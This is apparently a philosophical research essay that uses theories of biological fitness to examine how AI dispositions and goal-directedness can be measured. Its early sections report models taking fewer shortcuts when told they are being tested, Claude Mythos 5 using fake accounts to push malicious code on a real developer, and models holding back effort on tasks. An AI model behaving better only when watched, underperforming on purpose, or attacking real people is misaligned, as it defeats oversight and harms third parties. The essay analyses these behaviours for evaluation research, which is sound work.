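Researchers can check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by varying that suspicion while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single,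 fairly obvious trap, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an effect in the same direction in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He found that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

If Fable 5.2's result holds up, the model has at least two dispositions worth measuring. It is fairly likely to take a shortcut in this task when nobody mentions a test, and unlikely to take one when somebody does. A single average would hide this difference, and the developer mostly needs to know how the model behaves when nobody mentions a test.

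A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also be used to excuse bad behaviour. In the summer of 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. When AISI repeated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. Someone could therefore argue that it had shown only a harmless disposition to attack simulated people.

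The excuse that the model believed the people were simulated is weak. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model's reasons for believing this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Even if its belief was sincere, a model that readily mistakes real people for simulated ones, and attacks simulated ones, is disposed to attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

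XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or from the models knowing they were being tested, in which case it may not last outside the tests.

### Not trying, or not able?

A system may also fail to show a goal because it lacks the ability to pursue it. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a model that fails consistently may be trying to do something too hard for it. The measure that Everitt and colleagues proposed allows for this, because it scores a model against its own abilities:

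goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of acting at random, and "predicted" is the result the model would get by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model used all its relevant ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them any number of times. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height, so averaging repeated measurements gave a better estimate. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors from this test to simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower, which showed how tall its towers should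 have been.

Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average 16.2. It has gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, so it scores about 0.67. A second model that measures less accurately might be capable of averaging only 16.2 centimetres, and if it reaches that height it scores 1. The second model scores higher, although its towers are no taller, because they are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

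In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on tasks that involved measuring.

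Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then didn't. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers made a tower of blocks collapse to see whether the model would rebuild it. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly general feature of each model, at least when it is stacking blocks. The models are now well out of date, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

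### A circle of trying and ability

The method depends on the models trying hard in the separate tests. Suppose a model could measure a block ten times but always stops after one, whether estimating the height is the whole task or only part of it. Its estimates will be equally poor in both cases, the simulation will predict poor towers, and the model will score 1. Everitt and colleagues recognise that they must assume small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that their results support this, because the models did worse on the large tasks and the length of the text didn't fully explain it. But the results show only that the models tried harder on the small tasks. They might have been holding back there too, in which case the scores would be too high.

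We may not be able to measure a model's ability without assuming that it tries. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has an ability if there are some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. But Everitt and colleagues measure trying by comparing success with ability. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems. It may be trying every time and succeeding 40 per cent of the time, or trying half the time and succeeding in 80 per cent of those attempts. If we define ability and trying in terms of each other, we can't tell from the result which is happening. Fitness doesn't have this problem. Although Mills and Beatty called it an ability, an organism can be fit without trying to reproduce, just as salt dissolves without trying.

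Harding and Sharadin avoid circularity by testing whether a model is trying without requiring it to succeed. A model is trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose it answers 56 when asked for 23 plus 34, gives the same answer when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34", and answers 57 when asked for 24 plus 34. It passes the test although every answer is wrong. Evaluators can then discard the answers the model gave without trying and measure its ability from the rest.

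This model would behave the same way if it could add perfectly and was deliberately giving the sum minus one. Ehring's bird poses the same problem, since it may be failing to kill or succeeding at wounding. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't always settle such questions and suggest that researchers may have to examine the model's internal computation. Their test is also too coarse to detect laziness. A model that measures each block only once passes because its estimate depends on the block's height, even though it could easily have done better.

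A model that never tries is a harder case. Developers often train models on human judgements of their answers, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this makes a model less likely to try to produce hate speech without removing its ability to do so. But if training were so effective that no prompt could get the model to try, we would probably say that the training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an ability might also require a practically available action, meaning one the model has a reasonable probability of taking.

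Another way to avoid the circularity is to change a model's effort without changing its ability. Everitt and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash two versions of the tower task, telling it to "really go for it" in one and that its answer didn't matter in the other. It did better with the encouragement, especially when there were five blocks. The encouragement can hardly have taught the model to measure blocks, so the difference is good evidence that it had ability it wasn't using. Even with encouragement, though, its results were well below the prediction. It may still have been holding back, or the simulation may have overestimated how well the model could combine its skills.

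## Can a single number measure the disposition?

A weighted coin can land only two ways, so one probability describes its bias completely. An organism might leave no offspring, or one, or forty, and each number has its own probability. To rank organisms by fitness, or to predict how quickly a type will spread, biologists have to reduce these probabilities to one number. Researchers do the same when they give an AI system a goal-directedness score or report that it misbehaves in 2 per cent of tasks.

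### Why expected offspring?

Mills and Beatty chose the expected number of offspring to measure fitness, and so did Brandon. The expected number takes every possible outcome into account, so it rises if a young sea turtle's slim chance of surviving to breed improves. The most probable number would be a poor choice because nearly all young sea turtles die before they can breed, so it is zero for strong and weak hatchlings alike.

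Fitness also combines survival with fertility. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, multiplies the probability that an organism reaches adulthood by the number of offspring it can expect as an adult. Suppose a showy tail lowers a peacock's probability of reaching adulthood from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the number of chicks he can expect as an adult from 4 to 6. His fitness rises from 2 to 2.4, even though he is more likely to die young.

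But an average can be a poor guide to what will happen. In one of Sober's examples, a population of 10 either triples or dies out each year, with equal probability. Its expected size grows by 50 per cent a year and reaches about 34 after three years, although by then the population has a 7 in 8 chance of having died out. The average comes entirely from the 1 in 8 chance that it has reached 270. The biologists Lewontin and Cohen made the same point in 1969 with a milder case, a population that grows by 10 per cent in most years but has a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing 70 per cent. Its average growth is 2 per cent a year, yet it is almost certain to die out eventually.

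### Equal averages, unequal prospects

Two types can have the same expected number of offspring even though one is likely to displace the other. Sober imagines two A individuals and two B individuals that reproduce asexually and then die. Each A always has two offspring. In any generation, either every B has one offspring or every B has three, with equal probability. The expected number of offspring is therefore two for both types.

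In the next generation there will be four A individuals and either two or six B individuals. The expected share of A is

½ × (4/6 + 4/10) ≈ 0.533

Sober gives A's expected share of the population as 0.535. A started with half, so we should expect its share to grow. B's share falls from 50 to 33 per cent in a bad generation but rises only from 50 to 60 per cent in a good one, because a type's share is its own number divided by the total, and the total also rises when B does well.

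Over many generations the difference becomes large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brandon's example of one organism that has two offspring every year and another that alternates between one and three. If all their descendants do the same, the first will have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants after ten years and the second will have 3⁵ = 243. (The Encyclopedia gives 512 for the first, the figure after nine years.) When the number of offspring varies from one generation to the next, Sober therefore recommends the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. It is 2 for the first organism and √(1 × 3) ≈ 1.73 for the second.

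The ordinary average still correctly gives the number of B individuals to expect in the next generation, which is four, the same as for A. It fails when we want fitness to predict a type's share of the population, as biologists usually do.

The geometric mean doesn't suit every case either. Sarkar (2024) summarizes an exchange about this in *What Is, and What Good Is, Fitness?*. Takacs and Bourrat objected that the geometric mean deals poorly with populations whose generations overlap, and preferred the instantaneous growth rate. Autzen and Okasha replied but agreed that the geometric mean should not be the definition of fitness.

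### How many generations?

Some fruit flies carry a mutation that doesn't change their expected number of offspring but makes all of those offspring sterile, so the flies have no chance of grandchildren. Biologists could count grandchildren instead, but Pence and Ramsey point out in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* that other species have mutations that cause sterility only dozens of generations later.

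Leaving sterile offspring out of the count would not be enough, because fertility comes in degrees. Biologists would have to weight each offspring by how well it was likely to reproduce. That weight would be the offspring's fitness, which is what they were trying to define.

The timing of reproduction also matters. If two organisms each have two offspring, but one has them at half the age, the earlier breeder can have four grandchildren by the time the other has had its two offspring.

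Some biologists have proposed much longer horizons. In the 1950s, J. M. Thoday suggested measuring fitness by the probability of leaving descendants after a very long time, such as 100 million years. Pence and Ramsey object that any such date is arbitrary. In 1984, W. S. Cooper proposed using the expected time to extinction instead. Abrams (2009) replies in *The Unity of Fitness* that a type could have a huge expected time to extinction merely because it had a tiny chance of lasting for trillions of years, even if its rival were more likely to survive the next million.

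Brandon rejected all long-term measures because selection has no foresight and can't favour an organism for what may happen to its distant descendants. This objection is weak. As Pence and Ramsey point out, we can define the half-life of uranium by what will probably happen over thousands of years, and this doesn't imply that radioactive decay has foresight. Abrams explains how the long term depends on the short term. To find the probability that a population will go from state i to state k in two generations, we add up the probabilities of every route through an intermediate state j:

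P₂(i → k) = Σ P₁(i → j) × P₁(j → k)

P₁ is a probability over one generation, and P₂ is a probability over two. We can extend the calculation to any number of generations. A long-term probability therefore follows mathematically from what organisms are disposed to do in their own lifetimes.

### A definition that mentions population size

Sober's B individuals all do well or badly together. His next example involves separate luck. Four cows stand in the four corners of a large pasture. Two of them always have two calves, while each of the others tosses her own coin to decide whether to have one calf or three. The coin-tossing cows will have two, four, four or six calves between them, and these four cases are equally likely. The expected share of the steady type is

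¼ × (4/6 + 4/8 + 4/8 + 4/10) ≈ 0.517

Steadiness still helps, but less than it helped A, because one cow's bad luck sometimes cancels out the other's good luck. In a bigger herd more of the luck would cancel out, and in an infinite herd steadiness would make no difference. The biologist John Gillespie captured this in 1974 with an approximate formula:

fitness ≈ μ − σ²/N

Here μ is the expected number of offspring, σ² is the variance (the average squared distance from μ) and N is the size of the whole population. For the coin-tossing cows, μ is 2 and σ² is 1, so their fitness is 1.75 in a herd of four and 1.99 in a herd of a hundred. Shpak (2005), in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, finds this measure accurate as a rule of thumb but doubts that it follows from Gillespie's derivation.

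Gillespie's example was a bird whose nests each have about a 0.1 probability of escaping predators. If she lays ten eggs in one nest, she has a 0.1 probability of raising ten chicks and otherwise raises none. If she puts five eggs in each of two nests, she has a 0.18 probability of raising five chicks and a 0.01 probability of raising ten. She raises one chick on average either way, but the variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two. In a population of 50, Gillespie's formula gives a fitness of 0.82 for one nest and 0.91 for two.

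Sober concludes that when luck varies within a generation, an organism's fitness is not a propensity that the organism has. These cows don't affect one another, so the herd could double in size without changing how many calves any cow was likely to have, yet her fitness would change. If the pasture were crowded, herd size would affect how many calves each cow could feed, and the propensity interpretation can handle causes of that kind.

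Sober compares this to a coin that lands heads with probability p. We could subtract σ²/N from p, where N is the number of coins in a collection that includes this one. The result would not be a property of the coin alone, because it would depend on N, even though the other coins don't affect how this one lands. He doesn't raise this objection to the geometric mean, which doesn't depend on N.

### Is the disposition at fault, or the formula?

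Pence and Ramsey reply to the counterexamples by distinguishing the propensity interpretation from mathematical models of it. According to the interpretation, an organism's fitness comes from its probabilities of leaving various numbers of offspring. A model turns those probabilities into a single number. They argue that the standard counterexamples refute only the model that measures fitness as the expected number of offspring.

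This distinction greatly weakens Sober's conclusion. A coin-tossing cow has a 0.5 probability of having one calf and a 0.5 probability of having three, whether she belongs to a herd of four or four thousand. The number that best predicts her type's share of the herd does depend on the herd, but that share is itself a fact about the herd. Still, the distinction doesn't give biologists a way to compare two organisms. If one has a higher average number of offspring but also a much higher variance, we can list all the probabilities for both and still not know which is fitter.

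Brandon's response, in 1990, was to subtract a correction from the expected number:

fitness = Σ P(Q) × Q − f(E, σ²)

Q is a possible number of offspring, P(Q) is its probability, and E is the environment. Brandon called f a "dummy function" because biologists can specify it only after they know the details of the case. For the cows, f might be σ²/N, but it would be a different function for Sober's B individuals.

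The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Brandon's formula is a schema for many definitions and not a definition. The correction also has to cover more than variance. Abrams describes one type that has two, three or four offspring with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and another that has one, three or five with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Both distributions are symmetrical, with a mean of three and a variance of 0.4, but the second type has a slightly lower geometric mean (2.913 compared with 2.930) because its rare outcomes are more extreme. Other biologists found conditions in which selection favours a higher variance. The Encyclopedia argues that the list of corrections has no end, because competitors keep evolving new strategies in response to each other. If so, Brandon's formula is a set of measuring procedures with no account of what they all measure.

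Pence and Ramsey wanted one formula for all these cases. It follows an organism's possible descendants into the indefinite future:

F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) dω )

- ω is one possible history of the organism's descendants, including when each of them reproduces.
- Pr(ω) is the probability of that history.
- φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants alive at time t in that history.
- ∫ adds up the results for all possible histories, which makes the integral an average.

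The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition, dividing by t gives an average rate of growth, and the limit extends this rate to the indefinite future. Exp then reverses the logarithm, so F is the factor by which the number of descendants typically multiplies in each unit of time. For Sober's type A, φ is 2ᵗ and F is 2. For type B, each generation adds either ln 1 or ln 3 to the logarithm, so F is √3, or about 1.73. In this case the formula gives the geometric mean without a separate correction. It also gives early breeders a higher F, since t measures time and not generations.

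Pence and Ramsey's formula works only under certain conditions:

- The descendants must have some chance of surviving at every future time.
- The pattern of chance must stay the same over time.
- The growth rate must satisfy a technical limit on how extreme it can be.

Together these conditions exclude populations whose size changes chaotically and populations in which crowding affects selection. Pence and Ramsey admit that the first condition is unrealistic and that the formula is not completely general, though they point to more elaborate mathematics that covers the excluded populations. In *The Conceptual Foundation of the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Mayne cites Suárez's doubt that real populations regularly meet the conditions.

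Extinction is a more serious problem for F than the list of conditions suggests. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if an organism has any chance of leaving no descendants, the average logarithm is minus infinity and F is zero. Pence and Ramsey compare an organism that always has one offspring with another that has none or two with equal probability, and the formula ranks them correctly. But it would also give a fitness of zero to an otherwise very fit organism with a 1 per cent chance of dying before it reproduces. They suggest treating a population as extinct when it falls below some small size, but someone has to choose that size.

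The formula doesn't distinguish the cows either. F is 2 for both the steady cow and the coin-tossing cow, because after enough generations the coin-tossing cow would have thousands of descendants, whose separate coin tosses would almost cancel out. Steadiness is an advantage in populations that stay small, but a line of descent that keeps doubling soon becomes large. The formula doesn't include population size because it leaves out the cases in which population size matters.

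### Fitter at what?

Abrams gives up looking for a number that is right for every purpose. He argues that one type is fitter than another only relative to an effect, such as becoming more common over a stated period. On his definition, type A is fitter than type B over a period if A is more likely than B to be the type whose share has increased by the larger proportion by the end.

This gives different answers for different intervals when applied to Sober's first example. After one generation, A and B are equally likely to be ahead, so neither is fitter, even though A's expected share is higher. After two generations, A has multiplied by 4 and B by 1, 3, 3 or 9, with equal probability, so A has a 75 per cent chance of being ahead. After ten, B is ahead only if it has had at least seven good generations, so A's chance is about 83 per cent.

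Abrams's definition determines which type is fitter but not by how much. He accepts that the full set of probabilities, rather than any single number, drives all short-term change in a population. Biologists choose a summary of those probabilities according to what they want to predict. Millstein also keeps the full set, defining fitness by the probabilities of various numbers of offspring in a particular population over a specified number of generations.

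Mayne goes further and argues that the propensity interpretation never needed a single formula. He takes its foundation to be the claim that fitness is an objectively probabilistic causal disposition towards reproductive success. How to measure that success is a separate question, which biologists can answer differently in different cases as long as their measures suit scientific practice and make theoretical sense. They could even keep expected offspring as the measure for individuals and accept that a trait's fitness sometimes also depends on other things, such as population size. Mayne doesn't find this dependence surprising, since a group's size may well affect how a trait spreads through it. He attributes a trait's fitness to the population, and size is a property of the population.

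This seems to be the best of the responses, but if biologists may choose the measure after seeing which type spread, they can make almost any type count as fitter. Abrams's approach limits this problem because it requires them to state the effect and the interval, which they can do in advance.

### Two models with the same average

A developer who reports how often an AI model misbehaves faces the same choice of summary. Suppose one model has an independent 2 per cent chance of misbehaving in each task. Another misbehaves in every task in 2 per cent of deployments and never in the rest. If each deployment consists of 100 tasks, both models average two incidents per deployment. But the probability of at least one incident in a deployment is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) for the first model and 2 per cent for the second.

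| In a deployment of 100 tasks | Incidents scattered at random | Incidents concentrated in a few deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 1.96 | 196 |
| Probability of at least one | 87% | 2% |
| Probability of ten or more | About 1 in 29,000 | 2% |

The first model is like the cows with their own coins, and the second is like Sober's B individuals, who all have good or bad luck together. Which model is more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. If a single incident could leak a hospital's patient records, the first model is far worse. If the harm takes sustained effort, such as sabotaging a research project over dozens of tasks, the second is worse. If each incident only costs the developer a small refund, the two are equally bad on average. The developer therefore has to specify the effect before asking which model is more disposed to cause it, as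 Abrams asks biologists to do.

The two models also need different tests. If the developer gives each model one task in each of 1,000 separate deployments, each will misbehave about 20 times, and she won't be able to tell them apart from the results. If she runs the 1,000 tasks in only ten deployments, the first model will again misbehave about 20 times, but there is an 82 per cent chance that the second won't misbehave at all. To distinguish them reliably, she needs many deployments with several tasks in each.

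A count of incidents can also leave out delayed harm, just as a count of offspring doesn't show that the fly's young are sterile. A coding model might complete every task but leave a security hole that nobody exploits for a year. A developer who counts only what goes wrong during the task would record no incidents.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is an average too, and it can hide the same kind of difference. Suppose two mice each choose ten times a day between two squares, one of which has cheese. The first mouse picks the wrong square at random in a tenth of its choices. The second goes to the cheese every time on nine days out of ten and avoids it every time on the tenth. Both mice go to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, so if the researcher's model doesn't include the second mouse's changes of mood, both score about 3.7 nats a day.

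### What else is in the score?

Some AI measures, like Gillespie's measure of fitness, include quantities that are not properties of the system. MEG's upper limit depends on the number of available actions, and the score itself can too. For example, a mouse that chooses between two tunnels and goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores 0.37 nats. If someone opens two more tunnels, both empty, and the mouse never enters them, its score rises to 0.95 nats even though its behaviour has not changed.

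The score rises because a random guess now has only a 1 in 4 chance of predicting the mouse's move, while the assumption that it wants cheese still predicts the move fairly well. Dividing by the highest possible score doesn't remove the effect, since the mouse's score would still rise from 53 to 69 per cent of the maximum.

The rise makes sense if we treat the score as evidence, since the mouse is less likely to find the cheese by accident among four tunnels than between two. But the mouse may be no more strongly disposed to seek cheese than before. As with the cows, the number has changed because of something that didn't affect the behaviour. Goal-directedness may still be a disposition of the mouse, but researchers shouldn't compare raw MEG scores from tasks with different numbers of options as if they measured how strongly each system pursues its goal.

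The intention quotient, which places a system between the worst and best available policies, depends on the alternatives in a different way. Suppose a system reaches an outcome with probability 0.6, while the worst policy would reach it with probability 0.2 and the best with 0.7. Its quotient is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If someone adds a tool that would raise the best policy's probability to 0.95, and the system doesn't use it, the quotient drops to 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53. The drop might be reasonable if the system knew about the tool and chose not to use it. If the system had no way of finding out about the tool, the lower score would provide no new information about what it intended.

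Other measures depend on the researcher's choices, such as the list of goals and rules in *Agents and Devices* or the way Xu and Rivera draw random reward functions. These choices have less to do with the system than Gillespie's N has to do with the cow, because N is at least a fact about her herd. Everitt and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing a model's performance with what its own measured abilities should allow. But their score still subtracts the result of acting at random, which in the tower task depends on the sizes of the blocks.

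## Which cases fix the probabilities?

Millstein replaces an average with a full list of probabilities, which assumes that each organism or type has definite probabilities to list. Suppose biologists have watched the moths in a wood for several summers. Sixty per cent of the dark moths survived to breed, as did 35 per cent of the moths living at the wood's sunny edge. Only three moths were both dark and at the edge, and two of them survived. A new dark moth settles at the edge. Her chance of surviving could be 60 per cent, 35 per cent or two in three, depending on which moths we compare her with.

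Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An individual belongs to many classes, and each class has its own frequency. The moths in the narrowest class so far are the most like the new moth, but three moths are too few for a reliable estimate. She also belongs to narrower classes, such as dark moths at the edge that hatched in a wet spring, for which there may be no records.

The problem is best known as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every main interpretation of probability has its own version. The classical interpretation divides probability equally among the possibilities, so a probability depends on how we list them. On the logical interpretation, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, so it depends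 on which evidence we include. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief avoid the problem if they allow any consistent set of beliefs. But if they require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

Propensities face the reference class problem because they belong to set-ups. A coin has a propensity to land heads when tossed in a certain way, and any particular toss is an example of many ways of tossing. Hájek granted that some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem, but complained that they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities as a guide to action.

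Hájek's own solution was to treat every probability as conditional. The moth has one chance of surviving given that she is dark and another given that she lives at the edge, and the two don't conflict. Hájek conceded that this leaves open which probability we should act on. The solution also creates a problem for the propensity interpretation of fitness, since an organism would have no fitness as such, only a fitness given some description of it.

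### Everything relevant

Mills and Beatty wanted organisms to have one fitness in a given environment. In a note to their 1979 paper, they answered that all the causally relevant features together pick out one correct class. For a moth, these features include wing colour, which affects whether birds see her, but not the day of the week she hatched. *The propensity theory*, a 2007 restatement of their view, also relies on causation, and claims to solve the problem for single cases by using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality.

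This answer at least excludes arbitrary classes, and experiments can show which features matter. But a great many features matter. Even twenty, each either present or absent, would give over a million classes. In a wood with ten thousand moths, most of those classes would be empty and few would contain more than one moth.

A frequency can't be usefully estimated from a class with one member, though defenders of propensities could say that the moth's propensity exists whether or not anyone can estimate it. Abrams (2007), in *Fitness and Propensity's Annulment?*, raises a deeper difficulty with the example of a die. Relative to its description as a throw of this die, a particular throw might have a propensity of 1/6 to land on four. The propensity might be 0.001 relative to a description of the same throw as one along a certain path, from a certain height, with the two uppermost.

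These two numbers are compatible as conditional probabilities. But many defenders of propensities think that propensities are causal tendencies in single events, and one throw can't tend towards the same result with two different strengths. Either there are no such tendencies or one description must have priority. Abrams argues that it must be the most detailed one, which includes every physical fact down to the quantum level. If less detailed descriptions always fixed the propensities, quantum differences could never affect what an event tends to cause, and much of quantum mechanics would be untestable.

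Abrams then argues that at this level of detail, an organism's propensity to leave a given number of offspring is nearly always close to 0 or 1. If a moth has a propensity of 0.999 to leave three offspring, her expected number is about three and she will almost certainly leave three, so her fitness is almost the same as her realised fitness. The twin who died in the storm would have been less fit than her sister, because a complete description of the storm includes the path of the lightning.

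Defenders could question whether the propensities are so extreme. Brandon and Scott Carson argued in 1996 that chance events at the quantum level can cause mutations and so change the course of evolution. But Abrams also makes a weaker claim that is harder to dispute, which is that two dark moths in the same wood will have different propensities, even if neither is close to 0 or 1. A slight shift in the wind can carry a flying insect's scent to another insect, or hide the insect behind a leaf as a predator passes. So "dark moth in this wood" is too broad a description to fix any particular moth's propensity, and biologists use descriptions of this kind to explain evolution.

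### Chance in the circumstances

Abrams concludes that much of the probability in fitness concerns which circumstances an organism meets, rather than what happens to it in those circumstances. Suppose a bird takes one of ten equally common routes through a wood. A dark moth is certain to survive if the bird takes one of six of these routes, and certain to die otherwise. A pale moth survives on only four routes. The route determines whether each moth survives, but because the route varies, dark moths have a 0.6 probability of surviving and pale moths 0.4.

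Abrams uses an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit to explain how such a probability can be informative. Boiling water cracks a flask because particular molecules strike the glass in a particular way. Saying that the flask cracked because the water was boiling is still informative, since nearly any motion of the molecules in boiling water would have cracked it. Likewise, a moth's dark wings help explain her survival, since they would have saved her on most of the bird's routes.

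Mills and Beatty did not make clear what they thought was a matter of chance. They compared fitness to the solubility of salt, which dissolves reliably in water. This comparison implies that only an organism's circumstances are a matter of chance. But they also described an organism's fitness as a set of propensities, one for each number of offspring it might leave in the same environment. This implies that more than one outcome is possible even when the environment is fixed. The two descriptions conflict, and Abrams's arguments support the first.

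Mayne defends the propensity interpretation of fitness by arguing that it needs only objective probabilities and physical properties that affect them. It doesn't need the propensity interpretation of probability, or chance in fundamental physics. A weighted coin meets both requirements even if physical laws determine every toss, because changing the weighting would change how often it landed heads. Mayne bases these probabilities on facts about what would happen in circumstances that may never occur.

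Mayne's reply answers the objection that fitness would have to be 0 or 1. But it doesn't remove the reference class problem, because someone still has to say which possible circumstances count and how probable each is. For the moths, that means specifying the bird's possible routes. The range of circumstances then becomes part of the definition of fitness.

### Individuals and types

Biologists mostly use fitness to explain why one type spreads, and a type contains many individuals in different circumstances. If each dark moth has a 0.6 probability of surviving and each pale moth has a 0.4 probability, the chance that more pale moths than dark ones survive is about one in six with five moths of each type, about 1 in 60 with fifty of each, and less than one in a billion with five hundred of each. The difference in fitness therefore explains the result very well for large groups, but it does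 little to explain why one particular dark moth outlived one particular pale moth.

This supports Sober's preference for the fitness of traits. According to Mayne, Sober points out that individual fitness doesn't appear in the classic models of population genetics and that we usually can't find out what it is, because an organism lives only once. Sober therefore assigns the propensity to the population, in which one trait has a certain chance of doing better than another. Pence and Ramsey reply that a trait can spread only if the individuals that have it reproduce, so biologists still need the concept of individual fitness even if their equations don't include it.

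Both points seem right, but the connection between individuals and types is more complicated than Mills and Beatty's average suggests. Suppose dark wings help moths survive, weak immune systems harm them, and by chance the dark moths are exactly the ones with weak immune systems. Dark moths and moths with weak immune systems then have the same average fitness, because they are the same moths. To find the effect of dark wings, a biologist has to consider how dark moths with healthy immune systems would do, although none exist in this wood.

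Outside biology, too, statistics works better for groups than for individuals. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that predicting outcomes for many individuals at once eases the problem, and that purely statistical methods can efficiently minimise it. Those methods still can't solve it for one individual. An insurer may predict quite accurately how many of its million customers will have a car accident this year without knowing the right probability for any of them.

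### What has the goal?

A biologist can at least point to the moth. When someone says that an AI model has a goal, the goal might belong to the network's weights, to a single running copy, to a character that the model plays (often called a persona), or to the model together with its instructions and tools. Each of these has its own reference class:

| Bearer of the goal | Cases that count | A decision that depends on it |
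|---|---|---|
| The weights | Any instructions and tools that people might combine with them | Whether to publish the weights |
| The model with its instructions and tools | Requests from the customers of that product | Whether to sell the product |
| A persona | Conversations in which the model plays that character | Whether to change the character |
| One running copy | Repeated runs from the same point | Whether to let that copy continue |

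A product's name doesn't settle which of these we are talking about. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share their weights, but when Fable's safeguards block a request about hacking, Anthropic supplies an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. For blocked biology requests, it uses Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocks were about 55 per cent less common with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early tests. A customer who compared the two versions' answers about hacking would therefore be comparing different mixtures of models.

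Sober's complaint that we can't find out an individual's fitness is weaker for AI. A researcher can save a conversation at the moment before a model took a shortcut and run it a thousand times from there. If the model takes the shortcut in 300 of the runs, she has a good estimate, about 30%, of the probability that it does so in that one situation. Biologists can't rerun part of a moth's life this way. However, some effects of a run can't be undone, such as sending an email, so the researcher would have to simulate whatever the model had access to at the time.

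Rerunning a model also illustrates Abrams's difficulty. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one using computer-generated random numbers. If the researcher fixes those numbers and every other detail of the run, the model will write the same text each time, so the probability of the shortcut will be 0 or 1. The model still has a tendency worth measuring. The 30 per cent comes from varying the random numbers while keeping the conversation the same, just as the moth's 0.6 came from varying the bird's route.

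### The worse model with the better record

Suppose a developer compares how often two models take shortcuts, using records from 10,000 tasks each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 10% of 1,000 | 8% of 9,000 |
| Chats | 1% of 9,000 | 0.5% of 1,000 |
| All tasks | 1.9% | 7.25% |

Model A took shortcuts at a higher rate than model B in both coding tasks and chats. It took fewer in all, 190 against B's 725, only because it did mostly chats, where shortcuts are rare. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If each model did as many coding tasks as chats, and its rates in each stayed the same, A would take shortcuts in 5.5 per cent of cases overall and B in 4.25 per cent.

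The developer should usually compare the models on the mixture of tasks she expects. The overall figures would be a better guide if the models had caused the difference in mixture, for example if A kept talking users out of starting coding projects, because A's small share of coding would then be an effect of choosing A. So she needs to know why the mixtures differ, which the table doesn't show.

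Real products also receive different mixtures of tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users, while organisations apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research. Even if the two products behaved identically on every task, Mythos might have more incidents per thousand tasks because its users give it more hacking problems.

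The philosopher Denis Walsh argued in 2010 that reversals show that differences in trait fitness are not causes. He relied on a principle of Pearl's, which implies that if a drug makes recovery more likely among men and among women, and doesn't change anyone's sex, it must make recovery more likely among people overall. Walsh found that trait fitness violates this principle, because Gillespie's formula, μ − σ²/N, depends on the population size, N.

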